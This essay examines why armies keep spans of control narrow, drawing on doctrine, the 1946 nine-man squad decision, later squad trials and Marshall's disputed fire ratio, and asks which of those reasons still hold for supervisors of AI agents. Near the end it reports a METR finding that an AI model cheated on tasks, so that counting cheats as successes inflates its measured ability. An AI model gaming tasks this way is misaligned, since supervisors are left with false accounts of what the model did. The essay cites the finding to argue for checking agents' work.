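# Which reasons for narrow military spans of control still hold when the subordinates are AI agents

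## What a span limit is and the reasons given for it

Span of control is the number of people or units that one leader directs without an intermediate leader. A platoon leader who gives orders to four squad leaders has a span of four, however many soldiers are in the squads. Armies have mostly kept spans between three and about eight, and over the last century officers and management writers have given several different reasons for keeping them small.

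The same choice now faces anyone who puts a person in charge of a team of AI agents, each a running AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Whether the military figure is worth borrowing depends on why armies keep to it. The limit may carry over unchanged if it exists because the person giving orders can follow only a few things at once, but it has little bearing on software if it exists because soldiers get frightened.

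### Width and depth

If every leader directs eight people, sixty-four soldiers need eight leaders and one commander above them, which makes nine leaders in two layers. If every leader directs four, the same soldiers need sixteen leaders, four more above those, and one commander, which makes twenty-one leaders in three layers. Halving the span here more than doubles the number of leaders, and a soldier's report passes through two people instead of one on its way to the commander.

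*Command and Control*, a U.S. Marine Corps manual on the theory of command, gives an example from the Second World War. The Marine rifle squad entered the war with nine men, a leader and eight others who were not divided into smaller groups. In combat, many squad leaders could not effectively command eight men. The Corps therefore created the fire team, a group of four including its own leader, and enlarged the squad to thirteen. This reduced the squad leader's span from eight men to three fire team leaders.

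Extra layers slow an organisation down because information takes longer to travel up and down it, as the U.S. Army warns in *ADP 6-0* (2019), its manual on command and control. A commander who wants a faster organisation has to cut layers and accept a wider span. Extra layers also need more people to staff them. Bulen (2003), in *Maximizing Command and Control*, a paper he wrote as a colonel at the Army War College, wanted to widen the Army's spans to close some headquarters and free their soldiers for other units.

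### What doctrine prescribes

Doctrine, the official written guidance on how a force organises and fights, is less definite about the number than its reputation suggests. The U.S. Army sets no figure in its 2019 manual. It says that the span should not exceed what the commander can command effectively, and that the right number depends on the situation and shrinks as the situation becomes more fluid. The Army's reason for a limit is that, although more subordinate units give a commander more options and combinations, past some point the commander can no longer consider each unit individually and begins to treat them all as one inflexible mass. The only remedy then is to group the units under a new layer of leaders.

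*MCDP 6* (1996), a Marine Corps manual that the Corps still listed as current in 2026, gives the same reasoning in almost the same words and adds a rule of thumb that one person can effectively command three to seven subordinates. It also says that commanders who direct every subordinate in detail generally have narrower spans than commanders who state the aim and let subordinates work out the rest.

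Older guidance was tighter. The Army's 2003 field manual put the figure at two to five, according to *More Tooth, Less Skull* (Hoover, 2012), a study for the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies. The 2019 text gives no comparable range.

Actual spans are harder to determine, because the number depends on who counts as a subordinate. The following numbers for US infantry come from the Five Coat Consulting Group's page *Span of Control*, not from an official table.

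| Leader | People in the unit | Leaders of subordinate units | All direct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squad leader | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Platoon leader | 38 | 4 | 6 |
| Company commander | 130 | 3 | 7 |
| Battalion commander | 700 | 6 | 9 |
| Brigade commander | 3,000 | 7 | 10 |

The page gives the company seven reports, but the posts it names add up to six. In 2003, Bulen reported that a division, the level above the brigade, had three brigades, and that each unit below it also had three subordinate units, down to the company with its three platoons. Hoover gives two to five "maneuver" units, the ones that move and fight, for each headquarters from battalion to division. The table's six companies per battalion probably include headquarters and support companies, which would partly explain why that number is higher.

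The spans in the right-hand column rise well above seven, but the leaders at the bottom of the table have help that the squad leader lacks. A brigade commander has a staff that filters reports and drafts orders, and in larger formations a deputy takes over whole areas of the work. A span of ten at brigade therefore doesn't show that one person could direct ten others without help. The squad leader's span of two or three is closer to what one person can manage alone, though it reflects combat rather than work in general.

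### Hamilton's rule

The small numbers are much older than the manuals. *The Evolution of Military Unit Control* (Ney, 1965), a history written for the US Army, traces them to the Roman legion, where ten men under one leader shared meals and sleeping quarters in camp and fought as a primitive squad. Ney writes that the military profession has tried throughout its history to reduce the number of people under each commander.

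The British general Sir Ian Hamilton is usually credited with first stating a general rule for spans of control, in a 1921 book. *Span of Control* (Rogers, 1972), a literature review by an Army War College student, summarises his rule. Hamilton held that the average human brain works effectively when it handles three to six other brains. He wanted a span of three near the top of an organisation and up to six near the bottom. A leader with two subordinates would not have enough to do, he thought, and one with three would be fairly busy. He also allowed larger groups where each member had less responsibility. This explains why spans are wider near the bottom, since a corporal's subordinates bring smaller and more similar problems than a general's do.

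Hamilton drew this from military history and his own experience, not from measurement, and equally experienced commanders arrived at different figures. Hoover quotes Napoleon's opinion that no one can command more than five distinct bodies in one theatre of war, and Clausewitz's view that orders become hard to transmit with more than ten. The U.S. Army still prints Hamilton's sentence above its paragraphs on span, but only as an epigraph.

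Bulen, following the management writers Jacques and Clement, dismissed the usual span of three to six as having "no basis in theory or fact", and blamed a management consultant of the 1920s, V. A. Graicunas, for inventing it. The history is wrong, since Hamilton published his limit in 1921 and Rogers dates Graicunas's study to 1933. Bulen's complaint about the lack of evidence is fair, but his argument for wider spans is weaker. He argued that commanders can direct more units because modern communications let them do so from a distance and computers help them understand the situation. Faster communications do solve the problem of distance, but Hamilton's limit concerned the commander's brain, and a better network can deliver more information than that brain can absorb. The U.S. Army says a sound organisation should prevent information overload, and wants commanders to choose a span that still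 works when the network fails.

Rogers cites a 1951 survey of a hundred large American companies in which more than half of the presidents had nine or more executives reporting to them. If the human brain could not manage more than six subordinates, those companies should have been in trouble. Rogers argues that armies depend on tight control, especially on the battlefield, and that the same logic need not apply elsewhere. On that reading, the conditions of combat explain narrow spans at least as much as the brain's limits do, which is a reason to examine those conditions one at a time.

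### Seven reasons

Doctrine and the staff-college studies contain seven considerations that can support a narrow span.

- Morale: soldiers do best in a group with strong loyalty and commitment, and a leader can encourage by personal example only those people who see it.
- Training: a leader who has to teach subordinates needs personal contact with each of them.
- Leader replacement: death and wounds remove commanders without warning, so every group needs someone ready to take over at once.
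- Accountability: the chain of command gives each leader a definite area to answer for, and it is hard to answer for more people than one can oversee.
- Coordination: where work interlocks, so that what one subordinate does affects what another must do, the leader has to manage the relationships as well as the people, and Graicunas counted how much faster the relationships multiply.
- Attention: a leader can keep only a few subordinates separately in mind.
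- Decision time: when events move fast, the leader has less time for each subordinate before the next decision falls due.

Of these reasons, the Army and the Marine Corps directly tie only attention and decision time to span. The clearest statement of the coordination reason comes from outside the military. Rogers quotes the management writer Lyndall Urwick's rule that no superior can directly supervise more than five or at most six subordinates "whose work interlocks". Morale, leader replacement and accountability appear in the chapter of the Army manual that deals with span, but as general purposes of organisation or duties of command. It is a natural inference that they also call for a small number of subordinates, and officers have made it when designing units, including those at the US Army's Infantry Conference of 1946, which recommended a squad of nine.

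Training is the weakest of the seven reasons, because it can also be a reason for a wide span. Rogers reports the argument that a wide span develops subordinates better, because a leader with too many people to supervise closely has to delegate, and the subordinates learn by acting on their own. He also lists subordinates' training and competence among the factors that let a leader direct more people. A narrow span may therefore suit new recruits but hold back experienced subordinates.

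### AI agents and the substitution test

An AI agent combines a trained model, usually a language model, with tools such as a web browser or a program for running code, and software that lets the model take successive steps towards a goal. Four of its properties matter for span of control.

An AI agent does not tire or feel fear. It can still go wrong on long tasks, because the record of earlier steps may outgrow what the model can process at once, but restarting it with good notes fixes this. The trained model is a file, so whoever holds it can start as many agents as their computing power allows, without recruiting or years of training. An agent has no career and no legal liability, so nobody can promote, court-martial or sue it. People and organisations bear any legal consequences of its actions.

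The remaining property, that copies share their faults, works against the supervisor. If a model tends to misread a certain kind of instruction, every agent running on it will tend to do the same, and ten agents may all make the same mistake. This is a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail at once from one shared cause, so spares do not help. Soldiers who went through the same course also share some errors, though far fewer. Copies do not always behave identically, since agents with different instructions and information will act differently, so the extent to which their faults coincide varies.

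We can use these properties to test whether each of the seven reasons for a span limit still holds when AI agents replace the human subordinates. In this substitution test, everything else stays the same, including the supervisor, the supervisor's task and the time available for it.

When the subordinates are AI agents, a reason for a narrow span may fail, hold, or hold in a changed form. The Roman group of ten was based partly on who ate and slept together, and that reason fails because agents do neither. Reasons based entirely on the supervisor's own limits are nearly guaranteed to hold, since only the subordinates change, but how often a supervisor has to check a subordinate also depends on the subordinate. Other reasons hold in a changed form. Hoover notes that the number of units a commander could control once depended on how far a voice could carry. Agents on a network all receive an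 order at the same moment, whatever the distance, so that limit no longer applies. But the supervisor still has to read what the agents send back, and ten agents that run continuously can send back a great deal.

The span limit is set by whichever remaining reason allows the fewest subordinates, so removing one reason may not raise the limit. For example, if attention limits a leader to five subordinates and the need to teach them would limit the leader to eight, removing the need to teach leaves the limit at five.

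The test can also be reversed, so that an AI system replaces the supervisor and the subordinates stay human. Comparing the two versions helps show where a reason comes from. If a reason fails when agents replace the soldiers but holds when an AI system replaces their leader, it rests on some need of the subordinates. If it holds in the first case but fails in the second, that points to a limit in the leader. A reason that holds in both cases probably comes from the work itself, as one might expect of interlocking tasks. A reason that fails in both must depend on having humans on both sides, as the bond between a leader and soldiers under fire may do.

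## Sorting the reasons behind the US Army's nine-man squad

In June 1946 the US Army's Infantry Conference at Fort Benning, Georgia, recommended cutting the rifle squad from twelve men to nine. The committee that studied the question split fifteen to twelve. *Enhancing Combat Effectiveness* (Karcher, 2002) reconstructs the members' reasons from the committee's report. Some concern the men in the squad, and others concern its leader, the way orders reached the men, or the enemy. The substitution test does not give the same result for all of them.

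### The twelve-man squad in combat

The twelve-man wartime squad had a leader, an assistant leader and three teams: two scouts, three men serving the Browning automatic rifle, and five riflemen who made the assault. *Development of the Squad* (Hashim, 2000), a historical study for the Center for Naval Analyses, describes how the squad was supposed to work. The leader went forward with the scouts until they found the enemy. He then signalled the automatic-rifle team to open fire, joined the riflemen and led them in. Soldiers call this fire and manoeuvre, in which one group shoots to keep the enemy's heads down while another moves.

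In practice, enemy fire often pinned the leader down beside the scouts, so he could not get back to the riflemen. Two or three casualties among those five were enough to make the assault very difficult. The committee noted that squads had seldom used fire and manoeuvre during the war.

### The majority's reasons

The committee had thirty to forty officers, nearly all infantrymen, under Major General James Gavin. They started from the Army's dictionary of terms, which limited a squad to as many men as a leader "can direct easily on the field". The members took this to mean the number that one leader can control personally with voice or hand signals. They put that number at eight at most, and only "under favorable conditions", which makes a squad of nine with the leader included.

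Three junior members, a major and two captains who had served with platoons and companies in Europe, wrote that most squad leaders lacked the training to carry out fire and manoeuvre within the squad, especially once replacements began to fill the leaders' posts. The majority therefore wanted each squad to do one thing at a time, either firing while another squad moved or moving while another squad fired.

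The squad also had to keep working after losing several men. *Organising Infantry Part 2* (Long, 2015) reports that the officers thought a nine-man squad was small enough to control but large enough to absorb such losses. They rejected the Marine Corps' four-man fire teams because a team of four could not lose many men and still do its job, so after a few casualties the leader would have to rearrange the squad during a fight. The officers also doubted that a peacetime army could find enough soldiers for thirteen-man squads like the Marines'.

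A 1949 Army report, which Hashim quotes, also defended the decision on the grounds that new weapons would force soldiers to spread out further in future wars. Soldiers who are further apart are harder to see and shout to.

The committee's first version of the nine-man squad had no assistant leader, but the members later added one, who could take a few men and fire while the leader moved with the rest. Hashim points out that an assistant also adds to the leader's work, because the leader has to exchange information with the assistant as well as with the men he still directs himself. The change also weakened the committee's argument for nine men, which was based on how many men one leader could control, because the squad now had two leaders.

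### The minority's case for seven

The dissenting officers agreed that twelve men were too many, but they wanted squads of seven: a leader, an assistant and five riflemen. A squad that small could fire or move, but not both at once. They therefore proposed pairing the squads under a section leader, who could have one squad fire while the other moved. A platoon would have three of these sections. The Army had used a similar section in the First World War.

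This plan would have cut the squad leader's span from eight to six, but it would have added a layer of leaders and, by Karcher's count, twelve men to each platoon. It would also have let someone below the platoon leader carry out fire and manoeuvre, which the majority's plan left mostly to the platoon leader. Neither side expected an ordinary squad leader to direct two separate groups at once, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about who should do it instead.

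### What happens to each reason when the men are AI agents

| Reason given | What it argues for | What it rests on | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders travel by voice and hand signals | Fewer men | Means of communication | Fails |
| One man controls at most eight | Fewer men | Leader, communication and conditions together | Holds in a changed form |
| Enemy fire pins the leader down with the scouts | A simpler squad | Enemy | Mostly fails |
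| The squad must survive several casualties | More men | Subordinates and enemy | Mostly fails |
| Many squad leaders lack training | Simpler tasks | Leader | Holds |

The first reason doesn't apply to agents, since their orders travel over a network. But reaching subordinates is only part of controlling them. In a second history from 1965, *Organization and Equipment of the Infantry Rifle Squad*, Ney writes that a leader in ancient battles could control ten men, or even a hundred, as long as he and his men could see each other. Men in close ranks do the same thing on the same command, but men spread across a field act separately, so their leader has to follow what each of them is doing. Agents can all receive an order at once, as men in close ranks do, but they carry it out separately, like the scattered men.

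The limit of eight is harder to apply to AI agents, because it depends on the leader's capacity as well as the reach of his voice, visibility and enemy fire. The officers at Fort Benning based it on experience and did not measure these influences separately. Removing the limit on the reach of his voice might therefore raise the number, or leave it at eight if his attention was already the tighter limit.

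Enemy fire cut the leader off from his men because he had to be near them to direct them. A supervisor who directs agents over a network could do so from cover for as long as the connection lasted, though enemy fire would still be distracting.

Poor training of squad leaders is still a problem, because the substitution test doesn't change the supervisor. A leader who can't plan two connected pieces of work for soldiers probably can't plan them well for agents either. This is more a reason to keep the task simple than to keep the team small. It would mostly not apply in the reversed test, because every copy of a competent AI leader would be equally competent.

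The need to survive casualties mostly fails too, because whoever runs the agents can replace one that breaks down, except after a common-cause failure.

### Nine as a compromise

A smaller squad is easier to control, but a larger one can better withstand attrition. The Army enlarged the squad because of attrition just before the Second World War. Hashim writes that an Army committee concluded the eight-man squad was too small to take casualties and continue to function, and recommended twelve men. Combat then convinced many officers that twelve were too many to control, and the 1946 conference reduced the squad to nine.

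Figures from the later Infantry Rifle Unit Study (1966 to 1972) show how little room there was between the two demands. According to Hashim, the researchers put the average attrition of infantry squads at 30 per cent, judged a squad of five or fewer men ineffective, and found that problems of control built up when one man directed more than eight. A seven-man squad that loses 30 per cent has about five men left, which is too few. A twelve-man squad keeps about eight, but its leader starts with eleven subordinates, which is too many. A nine-man squad keeps about six, just above the minimum, and its leader starts with eight subordinates, the most he can manage.

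On these figures, the leader of a nine-man squad would often have directed about five men in combat instead of eight. Marine squads were also under strength. Hashim cites a Marine major who wrote in 1990 that the Corps' thirteen-man squads had seemed to number between nine and eleven in wartime.

A supervisor who is given eight agents because the Army settled on nine-man squads therefore has extra subordinates to cover casualties that agents don't suffer. Without attrition, there is no reason to start with more subordinates than the supervisor can direct well. The substitution test lowers the number here, although one might expect subordinates that never tire or die to allow a wider span.

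### The trials of the 1950s

The nine-man squad performed well in Korea, and the Army kept it at that size throughout the war. But senior officers increasingly wanted a squad that could carry out fire and manoeuvre by itself. One of them, the Army historian S.L.A. Marshall, argued for dividing the squad into fire teams. Over the next two decades the Army tried many other sizes.

In 1953 the XVIII Airborne Corps ran Operation Falcon to find out whether one leader could control ten men and two automatic rifles. The corps reported that he could, and that the squad could carry out fire and manoeuvre if it kept sufficient strength, but did not say how many men that would take. Observers from the Infantry School were not convinced that one man could control the squad.

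Exercise Follow Me, which ended in 1955, tested whether a smaller squad of seven would be easier to lead. The squad had too little firepower, could not absorb casualties, and was not clearly easier to lead. Karcher writes that control suffered because the squad had no assistant leader. Hashim writes that it had one, but that he was too busy firing his own weapon to help. In both accounts, the leader had less help as well as fewer subordinates, so the exercise did not isolate the effect of a narrower span.

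Later in 1955 the 3rd Infantry Division examined the squad again during Exercise Sagebrush, a large simulation, run with the Air Force, of a war with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The division concluded that nine men were too many for one leader and too few to divide into teams. It recommended twelve: a leader, an assistant, one team of four to provide covering fire and two teams of three to attack. Hashim does not regard this as a scientific test. None of the three exercises changed the Army's squad.

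The first systematic study followed in 1956, when the Army's Combat Operations Research Group compared ten ways of organising a squad. Most were single groups of four to eight men, which gave each leader three to seven subordinates. The researchers found no difference in control between these groups in open terrain. In more difficult terrain, or with more demanding tasks, control fell sharply once a leader had more than five subordinates. They recommended a maximum of five.

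Hashim adds that the researchers did not feel they could generalise from their results on leadership, and that they thought one man could easily command seven in open country and daylight. He finds this unhelpful because an army cannot change the size of its squads every time the ground changes. That objection is much weaker for AI agents, because a supervisor can stop three of eight agents when the work becomes difficult and restart them when it becomes routine. The finding that the limit moves with the difficulty of the work is therefore more useful for AI agents than the figure of five.

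The study also recommended an eleven-man squad, made up of a leader and two fire teams of five. The Army adopted it so soon afterwards that Hashim doubts the study had much to do with the decision. The squad leader directs two team leaders, who each direct four men, so the spans of control became narrower even though the squad grew from nine men to eleven.

### The trials of the 1960s and 1970s

In 1961 the Army tested squads of eight to eleven men, each with up to two machine guns, against live opponents in California. In the two squads without fire teams, one of eight men and one of ten, the leader had to direct some of the men personally while also controlling a separate group under his assistant. Both squads failed so early that the testers had to form another squad to continue the competition.

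The failure of the eight-man squad counts against the 1946 rule. Its leader had seven subordinates, one fewer than the committee's maximum, but still lost control when he had to manage two separate actions, so control evidently depended on more than the number of subordinates.

The winner was an eleven-man squad with two fire teams and two machine guns. But once it fell below seven or eight men, the leader had to give up the teams and run it as a single group. Leaders also tended to keep the machine guns firing by moving riflemen onto them, which left fewer men for the assault.

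The Infantry Rifle Unit Study, the largest of these efforts, reviewed combat experience from three wars and used electronic devices to measure the effect of fire. It used the term "basic infantry element" because "squad" and "fire team" carried too many old opinions. In some tests one man easily controlled five others, and in other tests one man controlled up to ten, depending on the mission, the terrain and the leader. After allowing for these differences, the researchers found that six or fewer men were easier to control than a larger number, but they considered it virtually impossible to set the size of a unit based on control alone.

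A larger group can get more done even if its leader controls each member less well. The researchers recommended an element of about six men, but Long reports that, according to an analysis of their data, nine-man elements had performed better. However, elements with two machine guns suppressed the enemy less effectively than elements with one, partly because the leader had to divide his attention between the guns.

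In a further phase the researchers compared squads of ten, eleven and thirteen men, all with fire teams, and all three sizes did well. The researchers judged thirteen too expensive and recommended eleven, mainly because a squad of that size could take losses. The Army kept the eleven-man squad into the 1980s.

Historians disagree about whether these trials vindicated the conference of 1946. Long thinks they did, and he wants armies to abolish fire teams. Karcher reads the 1961 trial as a strong endorsement of fire teams, while Hashim criticises the trial's report for not taking a side. Karcher defines a squad as the smallest unit capable of fire and manoeuvre, a definition that already counts against squads without teams. Long is right that teams break up after a few casualties, but this objection mostly doesn't apply to AI agents because it depends on attrition. The evidence on span is more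 consistent. In the systematic studies, leaders without subordinate leaders usually began to have trouble when they had between five and eight subordinates.

The nine-man squad in today's manuals matches the size the conference recommended, but it adds nothing to this evidence. The Army returned to nine men in the 1980s to save personnel and because the new Bradley fighting vehicle had too little room for eleven. Hashim notes that no test had shown a need for the change.

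### Soldiers in every trial

The testers varied the number of men, their weapons, their team leaders and the ground they fought on, but the subordinates were always soldiers. This makes their most useful result difficult to apply to anyone else. In 1956, leaders lost control above five subordinates when the terrain or the task became harder. Difficult terrain makes it harder for a leader to see his men and for them to hear him, problems that would not affect agents on a network. A harder task gives the leader more separate problems to follow, which would also affect a supervisor of agents. The limit could be lower with agents if they need correcting more often than trained infantrymen do. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to keep the leader, the ground and the task the same and change only the subordinates, for example by comparing recruits with veterans.

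## Morale and training

Two of the seven reasons for a narrow span depend on the subordinates being human. Soldiers are afraid in battle, and recruits arrive knowing almost nothing about it. A leader with only a few soldiers can stay close enough to encourage each one under fire and has more time to train each one beforehand.

### Marshall's argument about fear

S.L.A. Marshall, the Army historian who wanted squads divided into fire teams, wrote the best-known account of what fear does to infantrymen. In his 1947 book *Men Against Fire*, he claimed that at most one American infantryman in four had fired his weapon in battle during the Second World War. He also gave lower figures, and Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, puts his central claim at 15 to 20 per cent. Marshall's figures for elite troops were only a little higher. Jordan (2002) notes that he credited one airborne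 battalion with 30 per cent.

Marshall thought that men who served a machine gun together kept firing but most riflemen did not. He attributed the riflemen's failure to fire to an inner resistance to killing rather than to cowardice. He believed that even a healthy man who could endure combat had this resistance, usually without knowing it, and would avoid taking a life if he could.

In *Why Men Fight*, an article taken from the book, Marshall explained how a leader's voice could help. Men pinned down by a sniper will do nothing useful until one of them makes a concrete suggestion. Soldiers forget much of their training as the danger grows, so the leader has to remind them aloud what to do. An excited lieutenant whose men can hear him will get them to move when a calm captain who keeps his voice down will not. Marshall also thought troops grow careless as soon as the firing stops and crowd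 together for comfort unless someone keeps telling them not to.

The article gives no maximum number of subordinates, but its argument suggests a small one. A voice doesn't carry far in battle, and a leader urging on one frightened man can't do the same for another man fifty metres away. If every three or four men have their own leader, each man has a leader near enough to urge him to fire.

During the Korean War, Marshall proposed dividing the nine-man squad into two teams of four, each with an automatic rifle. Hashim reports Marshall's observations that rugged ground split squads up anyway, and that riflemen near the Browning automatic rifle fired more often than those further away. The second observation is a reason to keep men close to a powerful weapon, which an army could do by issuing more of those weapons without adding leaders.

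### The dispute over his figures

Marshall said his figures came from group interviews with rifle companies soon after they had fought. Spiller (1988), a historian at the Army's staff college, challenged Marshall's reliability in *S. L. A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*. He found that Marshall had often hinted that he had commanded infantry in combat, but his service file had no record of this.

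Spiller's findings about the interviews were more damaging. Marshall claimed to have questioned 400 companies, according to History News Network, or more than 600, according to Engen. Using Marshall's own estimate of how long an interview lasted, Spiller showed that the interviews would have continued well into the postwar years. According to HistoryNet, none of Marshall's notes record him asking whether a man had fired. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data behind the ratio "appears to have been an invention".

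Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, added the memories of Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to interviews in Korea in 1953. Marshall sat in a bunker with about half a dozen enlisted men, usually within a day of the fighting, and asked them what they had seen and done. Brennan thought this worked well for reconstructing a battle. But Marshall took few notes, and who had fired usually came up in passing, though he occasionally asked directly. Chambers concludes that Marshall's famous figure for the share of soldiers who fired was probably a guess. However, the figure came from the Second World War, and Brennan was recalling Korea almost fifty years later. John Westover, Marshall's aide in Europe during the Second World War, could not remember him ever asking who had fired.

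Engen compared Marshall's claim with Canadian records from the same war. Canadian officers who answered questionnaires after combat complained about too much firing and never about too little. British and Canadian weapons specialists studied more than a hundred rifle companies in north-west Europe and apparently found no widespread failure to fire. Engen grants that their silence isn't proof, but they were well placed to notice such a failure. He also accepts that some American wartime reports, independent of Marshall, described failure to fire as a problem.

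Even if Marshall's figure were right, his explanation would not follow from it. He rarely spent more than a few days with a company, so he could not tell whether the same men held back in every fight or different men did each time. Engen lists other reasons for not firing, including exhaustion, lack of a visible target and orders to wait. Canadian training told soldiers to hold their fire until the enemy was close, because early shots gave away their position.

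Marshall still has defenders. A letter writer in American Heritage argued that his ratio rested on a breadth of observation nobody else could match, and that critics singled it out because some veterans felt insulted by it. According to Engen, others cite the important people who believed Marshall, or object to attacks on an old soldier who can no longer answer, but none of these arguments supplies the missing data.

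Chambers summarises a more useful argument by Jordan. Jordan accepts Marshall's later finding that more than half of the infantrymen in Korea fired their weapons, but he credits the improvement to smaller squads and more automatic weapons rather than to the training changes Marshall had inspired. This would directly support small groups if the effect of squad size could be separated from that of the weapons, but the Army reduced the squad and added automatic rifles within a few years of each other. The Korean figure also depends on Marshall's interviews.

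The fire ratio is therefore too weak to support any particular span, but the case for having a leader nearby doesn't depend on it. Engen cites a large wartime survey by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, in which American soldiers said new men were more likely to shoot before they could see a target than to freeze. Frightened soldiers who fire too much also need a leader within earshot to tell them to stop.

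### Loyalty in small groups

*Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), by the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, draws largely on interviews with German prisoners to explain why most German units kept fighting when defeat was close. Shils and Janowitz concluded that political belief mattered less than a soldier's ties to the few men he lived and fought with. He usually kept fighting as long as his squad met his basic needs and gave him affection and respect. He was much more likely to surrender if the group broke up or he lost contact with it. Prisoners are not a typical sample of an army, but they could describe what had happened before their own units stopped fighting.

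*Combat Leadership Styles* (Kirkland, 1990) describes even smaller groups in the Chinese army that entered the Korean War in 1950. Each squad had three cells of three to five men. The cell leader saw his men every day, taught them, looked after their welfare, criticised them and fought beside them. The men were loyal to one another, but surveillance and the threat of force reinforced that loyalty, and the cell was small enough that nobody could slip away unnoticed.

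These Chinese troops had no tanks and few vehicles, but they routed a larger and much better equipped United Nations force. Kirkland warns against explaining whole campaigns by leadership alone. The UN command had also dismissed reports that large Chinese forces were in Korea, so surprise must account for part of the result.

Loyalty of this kind is a reason to keep the smallest groups small and to keep the same people in them. It is a much weaker reason for narrow spans higher up, because a platoon leader's four squads don't have to be close friends with each other, and neither do a general's divisions. Even in the smallest groups, the bonds are among all the members, so the limit is on how many people can know and rely on one another. This is easy to confuse with a limit on the leader's span, because in a squad without teams it caps that too.

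### Teaching soldiers and practising command

Like the cell leader, the US Army squad leader was also a teacher. Hashim quotes a 1936 book by Colonel Walter Wheeler, in which the squad leader lives with his squad at all times and is responsible for training it. A leader with eight hours a week for individual instruction can give four soldiers two hours each, but eight soldiers only one. A small group helps most when the leader has to watch one person, find the mistake and correct it. It helps less in lessons that everyone can take together, such as a drill.

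Fire teams also give future squad leaders somewhere to practise. In a study for the Army's Infantry School, Brown and Jacobs (1969) found that fire team leaders and squad leaders face essentially the same demands, except that the squad leader has to control both teams. A fire team leader can therefore learn most of the squad leader's job while directing only three or four soldiers.

Narrow spans create more junior leadership posts, since halving the span doubles the number of leaders at the lowest level. An army that has to expand quickly can promote these leaders, but giving them practice at leading requires an extra layer of command.

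Rogers reported the argument that wide spans teach subordinates to act on their own. This may apply later in a soldier's career, since an experienced sergeant may learn a great deal from being left alone with a problem, but a recruit who doesn't yet know how to clear a building learns little that way.

### The Army's interviews with officers

In the early 1990s the Army was considering removing layers of command to save resources, which would have widened its spans. The Army Research Institute therefore interviewed 55 officers between 1993 and 1995 about what made their units easier or harder to command. *Effective Span of Command and Control by Echelon* (Ford, Mullen and Christ, 1998) reports the results.

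Eleven of the officers described operations such as the invasion of Panama and the relief effort after Hurricane Andrew. The ratings come only from the other 44, who described warfighting missions. Each officer chose a mission and rated the effect of seven factors on a scale from -3 (much harder) to +3 (much easier).

| Factor | What it includes | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Unit continuity | Shared experience, settled procedures | 1.88 |
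| Individual characteristics | Skill and experience of the commander, subordinates and staff | 1.68 |
| Technology | Radios and command systems | 1.27 |
| Organisational structure | Number and type of units, structure of the staff | 0.83 |
| Task characteristics | Specialised knowledge, need for units to coordinate | -0.27 |
| External organisations | Other forces, civilian agencies, charities | -0.51 |
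| Complexity of environment | Enemy, terrain, time, uncertainty | -1.68 |

The two highest-rated factors depend heavily on training and on time spent working together. Of the 19 commanders who discussed their experience with their subordinates and staff, 15 said it had helped. Above company level, 18 officers said skilled subordinate commanders had made command easier, and three said poor ones had made it harder. No company commanders reported any help from their platoon leaders, and three complained that theirs were unskilled.

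These answers suggest that leaders most need a narrow span while their subordinates are still learning. Once the subordinates know their work and the leader knows them, the leader can probably direct more of them.

The number of subordinates troubled the officers less than one might expect. Five brigade commanders had between six and eleven subordinate units, and only one, who had nine, called the number a hindrance. Commanders of supply and maintenance units complained more often. Three of them led forward support battalions with twelve units each, and two of those three said their spans made them less effective.

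But these are opinions about difficulty. The researchers didn't measure how well anyone commanded, or compare how the same commander did with six units and with eleven. Most of the officers had only experienced spans close to those the Army already used, so the modest rating for structure can't show what would happen if the Army doubled those spans. The brigade commanders also had staffs to help them.

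Most of the missions were exercises, and only two came from the Gulf War. Some division officers said their exercise made it easy to meet subordinates face to face, which real distances would have made harder. Battalion and company commanders answered in groups of six that mixed captains with lieutenant colonels, so a captain might have hesitated to admit he had too many units to manage. Ford and colleagues considered the sample too small for definite conclusions.

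### Encouraging and teaching AI agents

The morale reason for narrow spans does not hold when the subordinates are AI agents. An agent has no fear to overcome and doesn't need friends beside it to keep working. The wording of an instruction can affect how well an agent performs, but a supervisor who finds a better wording can send it to every agent at once, whereas Marshall's lieutenant had to be close enough for his men to hear him.

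In the reversed test, where an AI system leads human soldiers, the morale reason holds because the soldiers are still frightened. They would also still be loyal to one another. It is doubtful that they would take courage from a leader that risks nothing, so that part of the bond probably requires both leader and soldiers to be human.

The need to teach subordinates also gives little reason to keep spans narrow when the subordinates are AI agents. A supervisor can write down a procedure once and give it to every agent, and a developer can train a new skill into a model so that all later copies have it. Teaching a hundred agents then takes little more work than teaching one. A mistake in the procedure or training spreads just as easily and becomes a common-cause failure. But each agent still needs the facts of its own task, and preparing those takes longer as the number of different tasks grows.

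Unit continuity, the factor that officers rated highest, works differently with agents. A supervisor who has learned the habits of one model knows something about every copy of it, which should make a large team of copies easier to direct than the same number of strangers. But when the developer replaces the model, much of that knowledge goes out of date for the whole team on the same day, whereas a commander's soldiers usually leave a few at a time.

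Agents don't hold back out of fear, but they can still cut corners. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, published an estimate of the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

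METR did not consider its June figures robust, and the figures measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can safely run without attention. But the gap between them suggests that a supervisor who judges agents only by whether a task appears finished may greatly overestimate their abilities and assign them work they can complete only by cheating.

Marshall's remarks on carelessness are more relevant to AI agents than his remarks on fear. He thought that soldiers let their guard down unless a leader kept reminding them. A supervisor can remind every agent at once not to take shortcuts, but someone still has to check the work to find out which agents took them. Checking therefore replaces encouragement and takes up the supervisor's attention. The limit this sets on the span of control depends on how much work needs checking, not on how many subordinates can hear the leader.

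### Where future supervisors will learn

The substitution test keeps the supervisor the same, so it doesn't address where future supervisors come from. Armies train squad leaders partly by having them lead fire teams first. If agents fill the junior posts, the people who would have held those posts don't get that practice.

In the earlier example of sixty-four soldiers and spans of four, replacing the soldiers and their sixteen junior leaders with agents leaves only five people, a commander and four leaders. When one of those four leaves, there is nobody below who has led a smaller group and could take over.

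The missing practice includes doing the work as well as leading others. A squad leader who has been a rifleman can recognize a badly chosen firing position. Someone who has never done the agents' job will probably find it harder to notice when the agents have skipped necessary steps, however many agents there are to check.

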